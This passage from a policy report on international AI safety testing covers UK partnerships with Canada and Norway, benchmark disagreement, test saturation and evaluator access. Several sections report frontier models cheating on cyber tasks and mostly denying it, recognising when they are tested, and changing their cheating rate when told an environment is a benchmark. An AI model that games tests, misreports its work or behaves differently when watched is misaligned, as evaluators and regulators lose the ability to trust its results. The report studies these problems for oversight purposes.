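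Britain has meanwhile made agreements with individual countries. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, updates a partnership from 2024. The two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices, and identify priorities for common international standards. They will share more information, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. Their safety institutes will compare evaluation methods regularly and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

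This is closer to mutual recognition than anything in the Paris Declaration, although the two governments refer to recognising practices, not test results. Britain and Canada can also use the Five Eyes channels to exchange results that neither would put in a public repository, which partly solves the problem of sensitive findings. The staff exchanges may matter more than they appear to, because Canada had no documented runs of a model in the Network's joint tests, and its staff could learn to run the tests by working alongside the British ones.

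Norway is a newer partner outside the International Network. On 12 November it signed a non-binding statement of intent with Britain, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the statement, a Norwegian government centre called AI Norway will seek closer cooperation with UK AISI on testing models, and the two countries will coordinate more on international standards. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the two countries intend to follow it with a more specific memorandum.

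Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its main subject when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). It could use the role to share British methods with countries that signed the Call but have no testing institute. These agreements are small, but each involves named institutes, to which the larger declarations assign no work.

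### A central institution or a network

Komaitis objected to the Call's third demand, supporting mandatory testing and common standards but doubting that a new global institution is the way to get them. Komaitis thinks the main problem is a lack of independent expertise. A few companies control most of the computing power, money and skill, so governments depend on those companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A new institution would not by itself give Kenya or India people who can test a model.

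Komaitis takes the internet as an example of a system that no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks, and another body, ICANN, coordinates other critical identifiers. Internet security developed similarly. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, an American coordination centre was set up, but it did not become a world authority. Response teams appeared in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they formed a forum, FIRST, to share what they learned.

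Komaitis proposes building AI evaluation centres in many countries and connecting them through common standards, accreditation, secure channels and controlled access to models. The aim is for an evaluation in London to be comparable with one in Nairobi, and for other laboratories to be able to reproduce a benchmark from Singapore.

The International Network's joint tests support part of this argument. Local reviewers noticed that a Malay translation had changed "forging" handwriting to "copying" it, and the AI graders did worst in languages such as Swahili and Telugu, where a distant laboratory would be least likely to notice the errors. Independent centres can also catch one another's mistakes. If every country relied on one central cyber test that contained a wrong file name, they would all get the same wrong score.

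But Singapore's dominant role in the same tests shows that a network can become centralised in practice. Connecting institutes doesn't provide the money and access needed to distribute expertise.

The comparison with the internet is weakest on enforcement. A network has to follow the internet's protocols to exchange data with other networks, but a developer can ignore an evaluation standard and still sell its model. It can also refuse access to a small country's institute with few consequences, whereas refusing the European Commission can lead to a fine. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is a very different technology with a far more concentrated structure.

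Supporters of a central institution can point to dangers that one country's testers can't deal with alone. If a model in one country can attack networks everywhere, other governments have good reason to want early warning and a place to decide on a response. A central institution could also include countries that no existing group has invited.

The release of OpenAI's Astra shows what an institution for convening states would need in order to work. If it had first learned that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack when OpenAI confirmed this, it would have had two days to convene states before the release. To do better, it would have needed a right to be told in August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that level, and evaluators who could check the result. It would also have needed its own threshold, because Critical is only OpenAI's definition.

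An institution without those powers would mostly hold meetings, but giving it the powers would require the consent of the United States, where OpenAI is based. The American position at the Security Council makes that consent unlikely for now. An institution limited to willing countries, like the ones the Finnish and Norwegian leaders brought together, could start sooner but could not verify what happens in American or Chinese laboratories.

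The two sides disagree less than the headline of Komaitis's essay suggests. The Call's second demand is for trusted evaluation in all regions, which Komaitis also wants, and Komaitis's accredited centres would need a body to accredit them. The internet also has central bodies, with narrow roles. The OECD's system for chemicals similarly combines the two approaches, with common test methods and laboratories in many countries.

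For AI, only a few jobs seem to need a single body: approving common methods, accrediting evaluators and receiving warnings about dangerous models. The International Network could probably take on the first two, since its members already write guidance for outside evaluators. Receiving warnings would be harder, because companies and governments would have to trust it with the kind of information the United States now classifies.

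## Why common standards are hard to agree

No attempt so far combines a test chosen by an outside body, a fixed threshold and legal force. China's national standard comes closest, but it lets companies write their own questions.

| Case | Harms named | Who chooses the test | Are the tests public? | Is there a threshold? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network's joint tests | Privacy, crime, fraud, data leakage, cyberattack and others | The institutes, mainly Singapore's | Mostly | No | No |
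| International Network's guidance | None | The evaluator | It contains no tests | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, and others that developers identify | The developer, and the AI Office for its own tests | The AI Office's tests will be private | Each developer sets its own | The AI Act does, but the Code is voluntary |
| NIST drafts | Deliberate misuse in one draft, none in the other | The evaluator or developer | They contain no tests | No | No |
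| US classified process | Cyberattack | Security agencies | No | Yes, but classified | No |
| China's national standard | 31 risks, mostly harmful content | The company, within a fixed procedure | Only the procedure | Yes, such as 90% acceptable answers | In effect, through registration |
| AILuminate | 12 hazards | MLCommons | The rules and some practice prompts | Grades only | No |
| ISO/IEC testing series | None tied to a test | The tester | It contains no tests | No | No |
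| Proposal by Anterola and colleagues | Cyberattack, biological weapons, automated AI research | The researchers | Partly | Yes, except for biology | No |
| Call for Control | None | Undecided | None exist yet | No | No |
| Paris Declaration | Cyberattack, CBRN, loss of control | Undecided | It promises a repository of non-sensitive material | No | No |

Better research could fill some of these gaps, but others would remain even with perfect tests, because governments disagree about harms, keep secrets and have very different resources.

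### Tests with the same label can disagree

A standard organised by harm assumes that a privacy test measures privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, checked such assumptions for five popular benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They collected answers from 13 open models and scored every answer with all five benchmarks' methods.

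The results were especially far apart for one set of prompts, ForbiddenQuestions. Its own scoring method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four methods rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of them unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions method counts almost any answer as unsafe, so the researchers left it out of several comparisons. Even without it, the highest rate is almost four times the lowest. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did. The sample is small, but it suggests that a standard that specified the prompts but not the scoring method could leave the larger source of variation uncontrolled.

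Agreement between benchmarks also varied by harm. On a scale where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated, the average was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. The fraud figure is weak evidence of agreement about fraud in particular, because a benchmark's ranking for fraud was almost as close (0.81) to its own rankings for other harms. The benchmarks may mostly measure how readily models answer harmful requests in general. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this part of their study exploratory, and it doesn't cover biological weapons or most kinds of cyberattack.

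A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for most of the analysis. Benchmarks meant to measure bias often ranked the models in unrelated orders, as did those meant to measure refusal. Benchmarks with the same score format, such as multiple choice, tended to agree more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

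BBQ, a widely used bias test, may partly measure reasoning ability. A typical question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias score companies report for a new model.

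Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several separate problems. If it does, a single score would be misleading, and a policy body would need several tests for that one category, which would cost more.

A pass rate also says little about risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The researchers suggest at least adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

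exposure = share of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse × how common such requests are

Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. In the sample of real conversations that Yu and colleagues used, self-harm made up 0.05% of requests and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of requests, as the paper's formula does, gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and about 9,000 for sexual content. (The paper prints a figure equivalent to 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A regulator would still have to decide how many failures of one kind are as bad as one of the other, because no benchmark can determine that.

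Some weaknesses in benchmarks would be easy to fix. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). A standard could require confidence intervals now. Agreeing on a privacy benchmark is harder because nobody can yet say which one is right.

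Cyber tests can be scored automatically, which avoids most arguments about what counts as unsafe, but the scores may not be valid measures of skill. UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. A standard that counted only successes could therefore credit a model with hacking skills when it had found a way around the task.

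### When models recognise a test

AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

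The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test when asked also behave differently during one. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) told models that their environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding that line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7% but hardly changed its predecessor's. If a standard allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass with the line and fail without it. The experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls the result tentative.

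OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose changed the results in opposite directions. In robot-control tests described in *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model act more safely, because the model may have found some episodes both more suspicious and easier to handle safely.

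Test awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so a standard can't correct for it by a fixed amount. Test awareness can also prevent evaluators from reaching a result. According to the commentary *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Apollo Research couldn't produce meaningful findings on one Anthropic model because the model was too aware of being tested.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulated use greatly reduced test awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to within 2.6 times the rates in real use. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers that the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so such a task is itself a strong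 sign of a test. This makes tests for loss of control especially hard to standardise. If every country used the same fixed scenario, it would also become easier to recognise as descriptions of it spread.

### How quickly tests wear out

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. This took 14 months, while ISO allows up to 36 months to write a standard. A committee that chose Tier 4 at its launch could therefore have published its standard after the test had stopped distinguishing between the best models.

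Mathematics may be an extreme case, but Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found the same problem in many fields. They counted a benchmark as saturated when its scores could no longer reliably separate the five best models. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including about 43% of those less than two years old. Benchmarks with more questions lasted better, as did those written by experts, but both features make a test more expensive.

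Saturation is less of a problem for thresholds than for rankings. If the threshold is completing a cyberattack, evaluators can still apply it when every new model succeeds. But they need a harder test for the next level, and they can't use the old one to rule out abilities beyond its range. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had this problem in June when it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones.

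By September, METR was relying mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic to assess the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This may have been the best evidence available, but a foreign government would find it harder to check than a score from a shared test.

### Which harms count, and which stay secret

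Governments agree most about catastrophic misuse. The EU's list, the Paris Declaration and Chinese guidance all cover cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. But governments are least willing to share tests for these harms. The American cyber tests are classified, and a good test question about biological weapons could help an attacker. There is also no validated test of the whole route to a biological attack, so the methods being kept secret are still incomplete.

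Tests for hate speech, political content and privacy are easier to publish, but governments disagree more about which answers should fail. China's standard treats an answer that harms the national image as a risk, while many democracies would protect it as political speech. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, notes that such tests measure concepts that depend on values and context. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found the weakest agreement between benchmarks in these areas. The two kinds of disagreement are probably related, since designers who disagree about what counts as a privacy violation will write different tests for it.

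Fraud is one of the few categories of harm for which common standards are easier to agree on. Most governments want to prevent it, evaluators can publish many of the test questions, and different benchmarks rank models in similar ways. The International Network has already tested agents for fraud in nine languages, but the results depended too much on translation and grading to serve as a standard yet.

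### Unequal access, staff and money

Two evaluators with the same protocol may get different results if a developer gives them different access. Anthropic gave METR access to Mythos 5.1, with its reasoning visible, for 10 business days, while the EU's Code suggests at least 20 for most outside tests. For Mythos 5.2 in November, METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms. It also published a separate assessment based on much more internal information, which shows that voluntary access can be extensive.

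Poor access also makes test awareness harder to study. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse. An institute that can only send the model questions can't repeat the analysis to find out, but the European Commission could try, because it can demand a model's weights.

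Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that would make such differences visible. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. If every report stated its level, a government could at least see how far a foreign result depended on the developer's own claims.

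Differences in staff and money are just as large. The US government's testing centre has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and most countries have no testing institute at all. Simple benchmarks don't need much computing power. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on advanced chips for their whole study, which a small institute could probably afford. Agent tests need much more. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack, with the 100 million tokens per attempt that Anterola and colleagues propose, would use a billion tokens to test one model on one scenario.

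Institutes have more trouble finding people than chips, because they need engineers who can spot a broken test, specialists in each type of harm, and reviewers for every language. If a standard requires all of this, a country such as Kenya may have to accept British test results, and its own reviewers may never see the errors that only they would notice. But a standard that every member can afford to meet will be too weak for frontier models. Members could share the cost of running the tests and have local staff check the answers, but both would need funding.

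### Why governments wait

Suppose a good test for biological risk would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $6 million to each of five countries. Together they would gain $20 million after covering the cost. A country that paid for it alone would lose $4 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Thresholds create a similar problem, because a government that sets them alone may drive developers elsewhere while its neighbours share the benefit of safer models.

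Governments don't always wait for their allies, though. NIST didn't when it published its draft on benchmarks, and the International Network built on that draft within six months. Singapore proposed the ISO project on testing language models. Guidance takes few resources to write, and whoever writes it first can influence everyone else. Governments are more likely to wait when a test is expensive or a threshold could cost them investment.

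The EU has paid for new tests in five risk areas. Keeping the tests private stops other governments from using them without paying, but it also means the spending doesn't help create common standards.

### The case against standardising now

Waiting to set a standard can also be sensible. If regulators had required a single test for discrimination a few years ago, they might well have chosen BBQ, and companies could have raised their scores by improving their models' reasoning. A token budget based on the International Network's 2025 cyber exercise would be far too low for today's best models. Researchers can abandon a bad benchmark in a week, but regulators find it much harder to do so once companies have built their compliance work around it, officials have nothing to replace it with and the public has heard that the models passed.

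An official test also gives developers a strong reason to train their models to pass it. Even without the exact questions, training on similar ones could raise a model's score. Ordinary training may also have some effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely, even if they never mention being tested. If this improvement appeared only in tests, a well-known standard could become less informative because models had been trained on what people wrote about it.

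The worst outcome would be a weak official test that replaced more searching questions. A regulator can ask a company to justify its whole safety case when no official test exists, but once there is one, the company can offer its pass instead. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

These are good reasons not to make today's benchmarks compulsory, but having no standard isn't necessarily safer. Developers already choose among the same weak tests, and they have an interest in the result. Using the answers in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, a developer could have reported that either 12% or 45% were unsafe, depending on which established scoring method it chose. Buyers and regulators would have had no common rule for deciding which figure to believe.

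### What a cautious standard could fix

A policy body could standardise procedure and reporting first, and leave the choice of test open. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that evaluators report the full scoring set-up, including the grading model, its version and instructions, the cut-off for "unsafe", and the evidence that the grader works. If evaluators also shared the tested model's answers, a second country could score them by its own rules without running the model again, much as the researchers scored one set of answers in five ways.

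This would largely solve the problem of incompatible scoring while leaving evaluators largely free to change their tests. It would reveal when a test, such as one for privacy, has poor validity, but it would not fix the test. It would also work less well for dangerous subjects, where the answers may be hazardous and only trusted institutes could exchange them. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily models recognise each test. Readers would then know which results to distrust, but models could still recognise the tests.

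Hiding the test items would stop developers from training on the exact questions but not on similar ones, and a model could still detect that it was being tested. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 they studied were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a test is valid. Outsiders found the flaws in BBQ because they could read its questions, so a policy body that hid its tests would need to let independent reviewers see them. Publishing some examples alongside a secret set that is regularly replaced would allow some outside criticism.

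Review dates most directly address the fear that a standard will lock in weak tests, provided that a test expires unless somebody renews it. A review on a fixed date may still come too late. The chairs of the EU's Code suggested a review every two years, but FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted only 14 months. A standard could also require a review when the leading models' scores become indistinguishable, or when there is evidence that models recognise the test. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark designers to set such rules for revision and retirement at the start. Brundage and colleagues would apply a similar rule to audit findings, which would lapse when their main assumptions no longer held.

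Replacing tests often would make results harder to compare over time. Evaluators could reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same models before retiring the old one. Review dates would also require a supply of new tests, so keeping tests current would depend partly on money and staff. Poorer institutes would find this hardest unless the members of a network shared the work.

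None of these measures would make a developer give evaluators better access, or settle whether political content belongs on a list of harms. Governments could avoid the dispute over political content by agreeing on a short list and letting each country add its own categories. Access is harder to solve, because under a voluntary system a developer can refuse the test, however good the standard is.
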